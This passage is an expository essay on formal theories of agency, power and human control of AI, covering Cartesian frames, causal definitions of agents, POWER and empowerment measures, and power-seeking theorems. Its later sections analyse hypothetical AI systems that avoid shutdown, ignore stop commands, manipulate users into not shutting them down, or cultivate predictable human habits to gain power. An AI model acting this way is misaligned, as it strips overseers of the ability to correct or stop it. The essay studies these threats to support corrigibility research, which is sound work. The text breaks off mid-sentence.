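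Garrabrant handles this with an operation called assuming, which deletes columns. If we assume that no meteor strikes, the agent controls four sets again. The definition is so strict that a single column, however unlikely, can remove all of an agent's control, so when we claim that an agent controls something, we have to specify which possibilities we have set aside.

### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

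Garrabrant proves that no set is both controllable and observable if the environment has at least one state, starting by showing that if a set S is observable, every column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it.

1. Suppose some column has a result in S in row x and a result outside S in row x′.
2. Since S is observable, the agent has a row that copies x′ where its own result is in S and copies x where its own result is outside S.
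3. If this row's result in the column is in S, it must equal the result of x′, which is outside S. If it is outside S, it must equal the result of x, which is in S. Both are impossible, so there is no such column.

If S is controllable, however, one row lies inside S and another lies outside it. Every column crosses both rows, so every column contains results both inside and outside S, and S is therefore not observable. In the example, an agent that could both control and observe whether it carries an umbrella could choose to carry one if and only if it wasn't carrying one, which is a contradiction.

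An agent with a single row observes every set, although it can change nothing. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explains that observing, in this theory, means being able to condition a choice on something. An agent with one row meets this requirement trivially, because it would choose the same row whatever the condition. An agent whose environment has a single state controls every set that contains some but not all of the worlds in its table, and observes none of them.

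In TURN-TAKING, Alice controls whether a occurs and Bob observes it. In INDEPENDENT, each player controls their own choice and observes nothing. In VETO, neither player controls or observes anything, since each can ensure that the motion fails but cannot prevent it from failing.

Adding a row never removes a controllable set. The senior robot at the warehouse gate therefore controls whether the gate is open, regardless of whether delegation works. Under Ciardelli's definition, it lost that control when it gained the extra option. Adding a row can, however, remove an observable set. For example, a bystander who gains a second option with different results no longer observes everything.

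### Duplicates and lost detail

If two rows have the same result in every column, they are the same choice for our purposes, and we can delete one. We can delete duplicate columns too. Garrabrant and colleagues call the remaining table the biextensional collapse and treat two frames as equivalent if they collapse to the same table. Garrabrant (2020) proves in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* that equivalent frames have the same ensurable, controllable and observable sets. Deleting duplicates also preserves tightness and rectangularity, but it would change any quantity we compute by counting rows.

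Merging outcomes often creates duplicates. In an example by Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent can ask for chocolate or not. There may be only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate, so the table has two rows and four columns. Suppose we record only how much the agent enjoys the snack, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. The two columns without chocolate then become identical, as do the two with it. After we delete the duplicates, this is left:

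| | Fruit only | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask for chocolate** | 2 | 3 |
| **Don't ask** | 2 | 2 |

This is a veto table. The agent gets chocolate only if it asks and there is some.

*Functors and Coarse Worlds*, a later post in the same series, shows that a set we can express at two levels of detail is ensurable at one level exactly when it is ensurable at the other. The same is true of controllable sets, but not of observable ones. An agent that observes a set in a fine description also observes it in any coarser description that can express it, but it may observe a set in the coarser description and not in the finer one.

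The post's example is an AI that has to say whether a number is prime. It can work out the answer, which makes it hot, and then reply correctly or incorrectly. It can say "prime" or "not prime" without thinking and stay cool. Or it can waste energy and then give either reply without working anything out.

If we record only the number and the reply, the AI observes whether the number is prime, because it can combine any reply to a prime with any reply to a non-prime. If we also record the heat, it no longer observes this, because it can't combine "say 'prime' without thinking" with "say 'not prime' without thinking". That would require a row in which it always answers correctly and stays cool, but finding out whether the number is prime produces heat.

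Uncertainty is harder to model when it is about a mathematical fact, as when an AI hasn't yet calculated whether a particular number is prime. A Cartesian frame starts from a set of possible worlds, and the number is prime in either all of them or none. *Category-theory-first approaches* lists the connection between Cartesian frames and this kind of uncertainty as a major open problem.

### Moving the agent's boundary

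What an agent controls also depends on what we count as part of the agent. Suppose Alice and Bob plan the dinner together and we treat them as one agent. Nothing else affects the result, so the table has four rows and one column. The pair controls all 14 sets that contain some but not all of the four dinners.

Garrabrant and colleagues define an operation called externalizing, which moves part of an agent's choice into the environment. If we externalize the choice of food, the remaining agent picks a wine for each food, so it has four plans. Its table is the same as the table for the agent that sees the weather, with food in place of weather, and it controls four sets. If we externalize the plan for the wine instead, the remaining agent chooses only between meat and fish and controls two sets. The reverse operation, internalizing, moves part of the environment into the agent.

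In this division, the part that chooses the wine knows the food. If neither part knows what the other has chosen, the two parts are Alice and Bob in INDEPENDENT, and each controls two sets. We therefore have to specify what each part knows about the other's choice, as well as where the boundary lies.

An agent also becomes smaller when it commits to ruling out some of its options, which deletes rows. For example, a driver who can take the seaside road, the highway or a country road may rule out the country road in advance. She then faces the same weather with fewer options. Garrabrant and colleagues call both kinds of smaller agent subagents of the original agent.

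An agent controls every set that any of its subagents controls. If one part of a team can guarantee a result whatever the other part does, the whole team can guarantee it too. But the team may also control sets that no member controls alone, so we can't determine what a team controls by adding up what its members control.

### From the table back to the order of moves

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes much of the project as "trying to infer extensive-form games from normal-form games". The normal form is the table, and the extensive form is the tree together with what each player knows at each move. Garrabrant wants to know when the pattern of repeated outcomes in a table reveals the order of events. Since an agent can't observe what it controls, the post suggests that what it observes must come before what it controls. TURN-TAKING fits this, since Alice moves first and controls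 what Bob observes.

Gurvich's theorem, which is four decades older, answers one version of the question by identifying which tables come from a tree where players see all earlier moves. Garrabrant's post doesn't mention Gurvich, but the two theories can be compared because both start from the same tables.

The theories also use similar methods. In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Garrabrant shows that an agent that observes S splits into two agents, one for the columns inside S and one for those outside. The agent with the umbrella splits into one that chooses between ur and nr and one that chooses between us and ns, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 rows. In a second operation, the agent chooses which of two games to play, so the numbers of rows add and the numbers of columns multiply. This is the rule we used to count strategies in a tree. We can use these two operations to build the table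 of any finite two-player tree from single cells. If every endpoint has its own outcome, these are the tables that Gurvich's theorem describes, apart from duplicate rows and columns.

Garrabrant's question is broader, partly because extensive forms can include moves that the other player doesn't see. The first umbrella table fits a story in which the weather is already settled but unknown to the agent, and also one in which the agent packs before the weather is settled. We can't tell from the table alone which story is right.

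Garrabrant also wants to allow coarse descriptions. The post's example of an extensive form is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. Suppose Alice can offer Bob a fair or an unfair share. If we record both the offer and the reply, there are four outcomes, and we can recover the tree. If we record only the money, both refusals lead to the same outcome, in which nobody gets anything. The table is still tight but no longer rectangular. Bob also no longer observes the offer, because no set of outcomes corresponds to a particular offer.

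### Agents as systems that would adapt

A frame describes what an agent could do if it chose freely, but not whether anything is choosing. We could put a rock in the agent's place and give it one row for each size it might have had. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead counts a system as an agent if it would choose differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, since its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

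In their first example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. Because of ice, it has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this from repeated trials, the mouse will start to choose left.

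To turn this into a test, Kenton and colleagues use a causal model with variables for the mouse's choice, its position and its reward. They give each variable a mechanism, which describes how it depends on the others. An experimenter changes one mechanism, such as the location of the cheese, and checks whether the mouse's rule for choosing changes. Two further checks show what the adaptation is for:

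- If we cut off all effects of the mouse's choice, it should stop adapting. This shows that it adapts because of what its choice brings about.
- If we make the reward independent of the mouse's position, it should stop adapting to the ice. This shows that it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese.

Under five assumptions, among them that agents always respond optimally, these experiments identify every decision and every goal correctly.

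Whether something counts as an agent also depends on where its boundary is drawn. If the heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would not adapt, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy no longer adapts after training.

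*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) turns Kenton and colleagues' definition into a set of conditions for "functional agency". The conditions include generating actions toward an objective and being able to represent how those actions relate to outcomes. This test depends partly on what happens inside the system, while Kenton and colleagues' test requires only observing its behavior under different conditions.

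In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behavior to pursue it. The frame must specify where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables we use, what counts as pursuing a goal and what counts as adapting. Kenton and colleagues had already noted that their own results depend on the choice of variables, and Abel and colleagues extend the point to the other three parts of the frame. For example, any behavior is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, so we need some further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.

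Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof and a principle for choosing frames to later work. The results on merging outcomes suggest that some things vary less than others. Once we fix the boundary and the available choices, an agent that can force an event at one level of detail can force it at every level that can express that event.

### Who is an agent in MATCHING?

Without the ice, the mouse's problem is MATCHING. The mouse goes left or right, the cheese is on the left or right, and the mouse eats if the two match. In the theory of Cartesian frames, the mouse controls nothing, because neither direction guarantees that it eats or that it doesn't. It also observes nothing. Yet by Kenton and colleagues' definition, the mouse is clearly an agent, because it goes wherever the cheese usually is.

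Conversely, something can control an outcome without being an agent under the causal definition. Suppose a timer opens and closes a gate. If we put the timer in the agent's place, with one row for "open" and one for "closed", it controls the gate. But it isn't an agent under the causal definition, because it would keep the same schedule if someone reversed the wiring.

Suppose Alice wants the hallway light on and Bob usually leaves his switch up. She will learn to set hers accordingly and will change it if Bob's habit changes, so she is an agent under the causal definition. But if Bob sets his switch by tossing a fair coin, the light comes on half the time whatever she does. Reversing the effect of her switch then gives her no reason to act differently, and Kenton and colleagues assume that agents don't change their policy without a reason. An experimenter who only rewired the switches would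 therefore miss her agency, but could find it by changing how Bob chooses.

To decide whether Alice has functional agency, we would need to know whether she can represent how the switches affect the light, which the table doesn't show. According to Abel and colleagues, the question has no answer until we choose a reference frame. In this table, changing only the agent's boundary can greatly change what the agent controls. Neither Alice nor Bob controls anything alone, but if we draw the boundary around both of them, the resulting agent has full control of the light.

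## How to measure an AI agent's power when outcomes depend on others

Neither player controls the hallway light in MATCHING, but Alice can still get the outcome she wants most of the time if she knows which move Bob usually makes. Suppose Bob chooses left with probability q, where q is at least one half. The light comes on with probability q if Alice chooses top and 1 − q if she chooses bottom. By randomizing, she can reach any probability between these two, but none outside that range. At q = 0.9 she can make either light or darkness 90 percent likely, and at q = 0.5 she has no influence.

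To study whether AI agents will seek power, researchers need a measure that covers cases where an agent can guarantee nothing but can still expect to achieve a lot. They have proposed several, and the best-known ones take the other players' behavior as given.

### Average value over possible goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. Such a process consists of states, actions, and the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to the possible next states. A reward function R represents a goal by giving every state a number. The agent maximizes its total reward, in which a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t times its full value, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Let V*_R(s, γ) be the highest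 total the agent can expect if it starts in state s. The power of s is an average over randomly drawn reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. If it can settle in either of two states, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Now suppose it can stay in the first state but has to return there after each visit to the second. If the second state is better, the agent can be there only every other step. Its POWER is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

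For a single choice like Alice's, POWER is the best expected reward, averaged over goals. In MATCHING she picks the row that makes her preferred outcome more likely, so she gets the better outcome with probability q and the worse one with probability 1 − q. The larger of the two reward draws averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3, so her POWER is (2/3)q + (1/3)(1 − q) = (1 + q)/3.

This model includes Bob's habits in the transition probabilities, like the ice under the mouse in Kenton and colleagues' example, instead of treating him as a player. If he would change his habits in response to Alice's plans, the formula doesn't account for this unless we include his reactions in the states.

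### Influence in bits

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, does without goals altogether. It treats the agent's choice as a message and the outcome as what a receiver gets to see, and asks how much the outcome can reveal about the choice. Information theorists call this quantity the capacity of a channel:

C = max [H(outcome) − H(outcome given choice)]

H measures uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The maximum is over all the lotteries the agent could use to choose.

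In MATCHING, Alice's best lottery is a fair coin toss. It makes both outcomes equally likely, so the outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who learns her row still doesn't know Bob's column, which leaves h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits of uncertainty about the outcome. Her empowerment is the difference, 1 − h(q), which at q = 0.9 is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

| q | Chance of a that Alice can reach | Average best value | Empowerment |
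|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.667 | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.633 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 | only 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

In VETO, Alice's empowerment is 1 bit if Bob always votes in favor, 0.32 bits if he tosses a coin, and 0 if he always votes against. But in TURN-TAKING and INDEPENDENT, it is 1 bit whatever Bob does, because the outcome always reveals which row she chose. These are also the two tables in which Alice determines a question by Ciardelli's definition.

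Turner and colleagues argue that POWER matches intuition better than empowerment in some situations. They also report earlier experiments in which programs that minimized a human player's empowerment acted as adversaries, and programs that maximized it were helpful. But an assistant that empowers one person can disempower bystanders, according to later work cited in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026).

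### Power without a number

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares how much power an agent has in different situations without assigning scores. The paper uses decision trees in which the agent chooses at some positions and chance decides at others, so each strategy produces a lottery over the final outcomes. An agent has at least as much power in situation A as in situation B if it can reach every lottery in A that it can reach in B.

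In MATCHING, Alice can reach any lottery in which outcome a has a probability from 1 − q to q. She has more power when Bob is more predictable, because q = 0.9 gives her a range from 0.1 to 0.9, which contains the range from 0.4 to 0.6 that she has when q = 0.6.

Oberman points out that POWER and empowerment can disagree only about situations that inclusion doesn't rank. For example, Alice can set the chance of a anywhere from 0.5 to 1 in VETO with a coin-tossing Bob, and from 0.2 to 0.8 in MATCHING with q = 0.8. Neither range contains the other, so inclusion doesn't rank the two games. Alice's POWER is higher in MATCHING, where her average best value is 0.6 compared with 0.583 in VETO, but her empowerment is higher in VETO, at 0.32 bits compared with 0.28.

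Tarsney's trees represent Bob's choice as a chance event, so an agent's power again depends on what Bob is disposed to do. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested something else, the others would go along. Given how the others would respond, each friend can bring about any pizza with certainty, so in this sense they all have absolute power at once. But none of them can force any topping, because nothing in the rules makes the others give way.

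### Other players with strategies of their own

In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos, with Alex Turner as mentor, extended POWER to several players. Each player receives a goal at random and follows a strategy that says what to do for each goal. To compute one player's POWER, we hold the other players' strategies fixed, find the best expected reward for each goal the player might have, and average:

POWER of player i = E over i's goals [max over i's actions of the expected reward, given the others' strategies]

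Stavrianos uses a team project to show how much an agent's POWER depends on the other agents. Your POWER is highest if your teammates carry out all your wishes and lowest if they sabotage whatever you want. Usually they pursue their own goals, and your POWER is somewhere in between.

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. The main theorem is that the players' POWER in such a game adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only if their strategies form an equilibrium. Each player's POWER is at least the reward they get, because they can always keep their current strategy, and these rewards add up to c. The sum exceeds c if any player could do better by switching strategies.

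Suppose Alice gets 1 if the light is on and 0 otherwise, while Bob gets 1 if it is off and 0 otherwise. In every cell of MATCHING, one of them gets 1 and the other could get 1 by switching alone. Each has a POWER of 1, so the sum is 2, although only one of them can get 1 at a time. If both toss a fair coin, each has a POWER of 1/2, and the sum falls to 1. Similarly, two beginners at chess can both have the power to win because each makes mistakes that the other could exploit, and their combined POWER shrinks as they improve.

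Stavrianos also suspects that if all players have the same rewards, each has as much POWER as if the others did whatever that player wanted. This conjecture needs a further condition. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the motion in VETO to pass, but both vote against it. Neither can pass it by switching alone, so each has the lowest possible POWER, even though they have the same goals and their strategies form an equilibrium.

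Turner explained in the comments that he had first thought of power as the ability to get your way however hard everyone else tries to stop you. He decided that this wasn't quite right and that power should be measured against what the others are actually doing. A reader replied that this makes the measure subtler but also makes it necessary to find out what the others will do, which is difficult. Turner acknowledged that the measure also omits the advantage of committing first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel can make the other swerve, but a measure that holds the other driver's strategy fixed can't show this.

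### Average guaranteed value

An advantage of the idea that Turner set aside is that we can compute it from the rules alone. We draw each outcome's reward at random as before, but now measure the reward Alice can guarantee whatever Bob does. This measure has two versions, depending on whether Alice picks her row before Bob chooses his column or after seeing it. We consider only pure strategies.

For INDEPENDENT, we can find both averages by counting forceable sets:

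1. Draw a threshold t between 0 and 1 at random. The average of any quantity between 0 and 1 equals the probability that it exceeds t.
2. Alice's guaranteed value exceeds t exactly when she can force the set of outcomes whose rewards are above t.
3. The four rewards and the threshold are five independent random numbers, so the threshold is equally likely to take any of the five places in their order. The set of outcomes above it therefore has 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 members with probability 1/5 each, and all sets of the same size are equally likely.
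4. If Alice commits first, she can force no single outcome, two of the six pairs, all the triples and the whole set. Her average is 1/5 × (0 + 0 + 2/6 + 1 + 1) = 7/15.
5. If she sees Bob's choice, she can reach four of the six pairs. Her average is 1/5 × (0 + 0 + 4/6 + 1 + 1) = 8/15.

The same method works for the other tables. For comparison, the last two columns give Alice's average best value if Bob chooses his column by tossing a fair coin.

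| | Guaranteed, commits first | Guaranteed, sees Bob's choice | Against a coin toss, commits first | Against a coin toss, sees Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TURN-TAKING | 7/12 (0.583) | 7/12 (0.583) | 0.646 | 0.667 |
| VETO | 1/2 (0.5) | 1/2 (0.5) | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| INDEPENDENT | 7/15 (0.467) | 8/15 (0.533) | 0.617 | 0.667 |
| MATCHING | 1/3 (0.333) | 2/3 (0.667) | 0.5 | 0.667 |

In the two tight tables, TURN-TAKING and VETO, Alice can guarantee the same value in both versions. This is true of every tight game form, for each goal as well as on average, because answering never secures more than guaranteeing in such a form. We can therefore state an agent's guaranteed power there without knowing who sees whose choice. The differences in the other two tables come entirely from their gaps.

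We can't do this for averages against an assumed opponent, even in a tight game form. In TURN-TAKING, suppose Alice values b at 0.9, a at 0.6 and c at 0.1. If Bob's plan depends on a coin toss she can't see, letting him choose gives her 0.5 on average, so she takes a and gets 0.6. If she sees that he plans to pick b, she lets him choose and gets 0.9. Across all goals, seeing his plan raises her average from 0.646 to 0.667. The average also depends on how he plays. In VETO it is 1/2 if he always votes against and 2/3 if he always votes in favor.

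Secret lotteries increase the expected value Alice can guarantee. In MATCHING, a hidden coin toss raises her average guaranteed value from 1/3 to 1/2. Oberman uses guaranteed values that allow such lotteries to measure how much power a person keeps when an AI gives advice.

Guaranteed power also differs from POWER when summed over the players. In TURN-TAKING, Bob's average guaranteed value is 5/12 and Alice's is 7/12, so they sum to 1. The sum is 1 in any tight two-player game form because, for every set of outcomes, either Alice can force the outcome into the set or Bob can keep it out. When both players commit without seeing the other's choice, gaps lower the sum, to 14/15 in INDEPENDENT and 2/3 in MATCHING.

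So if we change the rules but keep them tight and keep the same outcomes, Bob loses whatever Alice gains in average guaranteed value. Closing a gap, however, can raise one player's average without lowering the other's. For example, if Bob may choose the wine after hearing what Alice will cook, his average rises from 7/15 to 8/15, and hers stays at 7/15.

### Do agents seek power by default?

Many arguments that advanced AI could endanger humanity rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as survival or money, help with almost any goal. If power is one of them, we might be able to predict that an AI will seek it even if we don't know its final goal.

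Turner and colleagues make this precise by permuting rewards. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, each with a different reward, and one of the states is shutdown. Only six of the 24 ways to assign these rewards to the states make shutdown the best. In the other 18, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. More generally, if the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, with the states relabeled, then under suitable conditions at least as many permutations favor the first action as the second. In Pac-Man, for example, an immediate death leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, although few resemble the game's actual score.

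Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they don't yet understand formally whether, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others.

Tarsney gives the agent a utility for each final outcome instead of assuming that it maximizes a sum of rewards over time. Three assumptions represent our ignorance of the agent's goals: swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely assignment of utilities, no range of utilities is ruled out in advance, and the agent is almost certain to care about something. Tarsney calls such an agent random and asks which of two situations it will choose.

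| Ordering | One situation gives more power if | A random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | its lotteries include all the other's and some more | with probability above one half |
| Interiority | the other's lotteries all lie inside its own set, away from the edge | with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after we swap some outcomes | with probability at least one half |
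| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after we swap some outcomes | with probability above one half |

Survival is an example of inclusion, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery available and a surviving agent can usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information is similar, since an agent can always ignore it. Money and computing power are closer to examples of interiority if they help with every goal.

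The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, objects that such results are true by definition if "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends. Tarsney grants that the first two results are elementary but argues that they still have consequences. In the case of interiority, for example, the agent will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome for the chance of more power.

These orderings leave many pairs of situations unranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could serve the same purpose. Suppose there are three outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the other two prefers the first situation, where its expected utility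 is 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility is 3/5 rather than 1/2. So the situation a random agent is more likely to choose depends on which kind of goal is more common.

The ranking matters less if the agent might gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every agent in Tarsney's framework likes absolute power at least as much as any other situation, and almost absolute power is nearly as attractive. If the agent is instead one of many players of comparable strength, seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. The theorems then predict much less, so even a prediction about the agent's motives depends on what we assume about the other players.

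### Thorstad's objections

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that these theorems don't support the claim that matters for catastrophic risk, which is that many kinds of agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. The theorems are about weaker claims, such as that agents tend to keep their options open or avoid shutdown. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

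This objection is strongest against models in which people do nothing. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proposed one in 2015. The universe consists of regions, humans live in one of them, and the agent moves resources between regions to maximize a weighted sum. The agent strips a region of resources if it can produce more value elsewhere. But the humans have no strategies, so we can't use the model to work out what they could prevent. Thorstad also notes that the designers could give the human region a high weight, and the agent would then send resources there.

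Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concentrates on Turner and colleagues' theorem. One argument is about how to count states. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Either agents really would enter, which gives us an easy way to make them harmless, or a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as roughly the same. In the second case, we had no reason to expect it to avoid shutdown just because shutdown was a single state.

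An agent that can settle in any of n states has an average best value of n/(n + 1). A Dreamland of nine such states therefore has a POWER of 0.9, compared with 1/2 for shutdown, even if nobody outside could tell Dreamland from shutdown. So POWER depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, unlike the ability to force a given event.

The other argument is that we can't infer how likely an AI's goal is by counting permutations of values. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and strongly prefers to help. If we permute the values of these acts, helping is best in only a quarter of the permutations. Yet upbringing and moral learning made this person's decent values likely. Similarly, an AI's goals come from training. Turner and colleagues had conceded part of this point, noting that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice.

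Tarsney's paper partly answers Thorstad's 2024 criticism by showing that a tendency toward power doesn't depend on a particular model of reward, but it doesn't argue that the goals of real AI agents are anything like random. Tarsney adds that some agents may be averse to seeking power as such, so nobody could be certain how they would choose. But Tarsney also observes that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be reason enough to worry. Thorstad's 2026 paper doesn't discuss Tarsney's orderings.

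Turner has since become more cautious about how training produces goals. Stavrianos's post on Turner's site now opens with a warning against thinking of reward functions as specifying an AI's goals. Rewards shape how a system computes its choices, but obtaining reward need not be the system's goal. A theorem about most reward functions therefore doesn't directly show what most trained systems will do.

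### Claims that an AI agent seeks power

To say that an action increases an agent's power, we have to choose a measure of power and state what the other players do or could do. Suppose an AI can move from a situation like VETO to one like INDEPENDENT, and must commit before Bob chooses. Its average best value rises from 0.583 to 0.617 if Bob tosses a coin, but the average value it can guarantee whatever Bob does falls from 0.5 to 0.467. Whether the AI has sought power therefore depends on whether we expect Bob to toss a coin or consider the worst he could do.

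An agent's measured power can also rise without any action of its own. If Bob stops tossing a coin and chooses left nine times out of ten, Alice's average best value in MATCHING increases from 0.5 to 0.633, although she can't force anything new. An AI could deliberately cause the same increase by encouraging people to form predictable habits. A measure based only on guaranteed sets would miss this increase, but the AI would lose the advantage if people changed their habits.

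A gain in power for the AI doesn't always mean a loss for people. If friends who argue over every pizza became as deferential as the group in Tarsney's example, each of them would gain power in Tarsney's sense. But in a tight game form between an AI and one person, the averages of guaranteed value add up to 1, so if the rules change while the outcomes stay the same and the game form stays tight, the AI can gain only at that person's expense. This gives designers a reason to examine guaranteed power before deployment, and they can compute it without predicting what people will do or what the AI will learn about their choices. They can't infer from it whether the AI will want to use that power, since an agent that can force a shutdown has the same list of forceable sets whether or not it intends to.

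## How to judge whether people keep control over an AI system

Lists of forceable sets also show what people can do to an AI system. Suppose a person chooses "stop" or "allow" while the system chooses "decline" or "work", and the system runs only if the choices are "allow" and "work".

| SHUTDOWN | System: decline | System: work |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: stop** | off | off |
| **Person: allow** | off | run |

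This is VETO, with "off" for a and "run" for b. The person can force "off" but can't force "run", because the system may decline. In the theory of Cartesian frames, "off" is therefore ensurable but not controllable, and the person controls nothing. But the person can still turn the system off, which is the power that matters most in an emergency.

If a log also records who caused the stop, "off" splits into two outcomes.

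| | System: decline | System: work |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: stop** | stopped by person | stopped by person |
| **Person: allow** | declined by system | run |

This table is TURN-TAKING with the person moving first. The person now controls whether the outcome is "stopped by person", because one row guarantees it and the other rules it out. The log gives the person no new power over the machine, since one row still keeps it off and neither makes it run. But readers of the log can now tell who is responsible. When both sides would have prevented the run, the log records that the person stopped it. If it recorded the system instead, the table would be TURN-TAKING with the system moving first.

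### When the system can ignore a stop

Both tables assume that "stop" always works. Suppose the system can also run regardless of what the person chooses.

| | System: decline | System: work if allowed | System: run regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: stop** | off | off | run |
| **Person: allow** | off | run | run |

Both rows now have the range {off, run}, so the person can no longer force {off}. The system can now force {run}. The table has no gap before or after the change, so whenever the person loses the power to force a set, the system gains the power to force its complement. The average guaranteed value was 1/2 for each side in SHUTDOWN and is now 1/3 for the person and 2/3 for the system.

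This loss occurs whether or not the system would ever ignore a stop. If the system always works when allowed and stops when told, the person gets whichever outcome they want in both tables, and their POWER, the average best value against known behavior, stays at 2/3. Definitions of human control differ on such cases. Some require a guarantee that holds against everything the system could do. Others describe what people can achieve given the system's known behavior, or average people's success over many goals or situations.

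### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or turn it off. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, made part of this idea precise. In their example, a chatbot learns to maximize the time that a user spends talking to it. It might talk the user out of requesting a shutdown, or open a new chat window after the user has requested one. They call a system shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

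- Obedience: if the user requests a shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the user requests a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect continuing to be worse. The system must behave in a way that ensures this, for example by not deceiving the user.
- Caution: shutting down would leave the user with an expected utility of at least zero, which stands for a neutral result.

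A system that meets all three conditions never leaves the user with a negative expected utility. Shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, the user requests a shutdown and the system obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. Without the third condition, the system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a vigilant user need not shut down a system if that would be a disaster.

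These conditions apply to the strategy the system actually follows. In the table with three columns, "work if allowed" is obedient, although the person can't force "off" as long as the third column exists. Obedience therefore describes what the person can achieve by responding to behavior they know. Carey and Everitt prefer a definition based on behavior partly because people can test it without knowing how the system works inside.

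They also show why it isn't enough for a system to shut down whenever that would be best for the user. A chatbot could manipulate the user into asking for the opposite of what they want and then do the opposite of what they ask. The user would get the right result only if the chatbot was right about their values. If the user came to care only about having instructions followed, the expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 for a shutdown.

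In 2020, Alex Turner proposed that people are in control of a system if it would still not obstruct them after they changed their minds. Carey and Everitt prove that a system passes this test, for all changes of mind that leave the user vigilant, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Unlike a forceable set, which gives a guarantee over everything the system might do, their theorem gives one over everything the person might want.

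Building a system that meets the conditions is hard because vigilance and caution depend on the user's true utility, and designers who knew it would have much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt found that three earlier methods meet the conditions only under strong assumptions. One of these methods has the AI system learn what the human wants while trying to provide it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains that such a system accepts shutdown in a model called the off-switch game, but only because it is already trying to maximize the human's utility and is unsure what that is. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks deference to people strictly above the system's task. This gives exact corrigibility in one round of an off-switch game, but the proof only limits the probability of a violation over many rounds with imperfectly learned objectives.

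### An adviser that can only talk

Oberman examines whether people need a shutdown button for an AI system that can only give advice, which they are free to ignore. In the model, reliance on the system grows with use. For example, a driver asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later, the driver can no longer work out the route alone.

Let ε_t be the probability that the person follows the advice in round t. Otherwise, the person does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to the recursion

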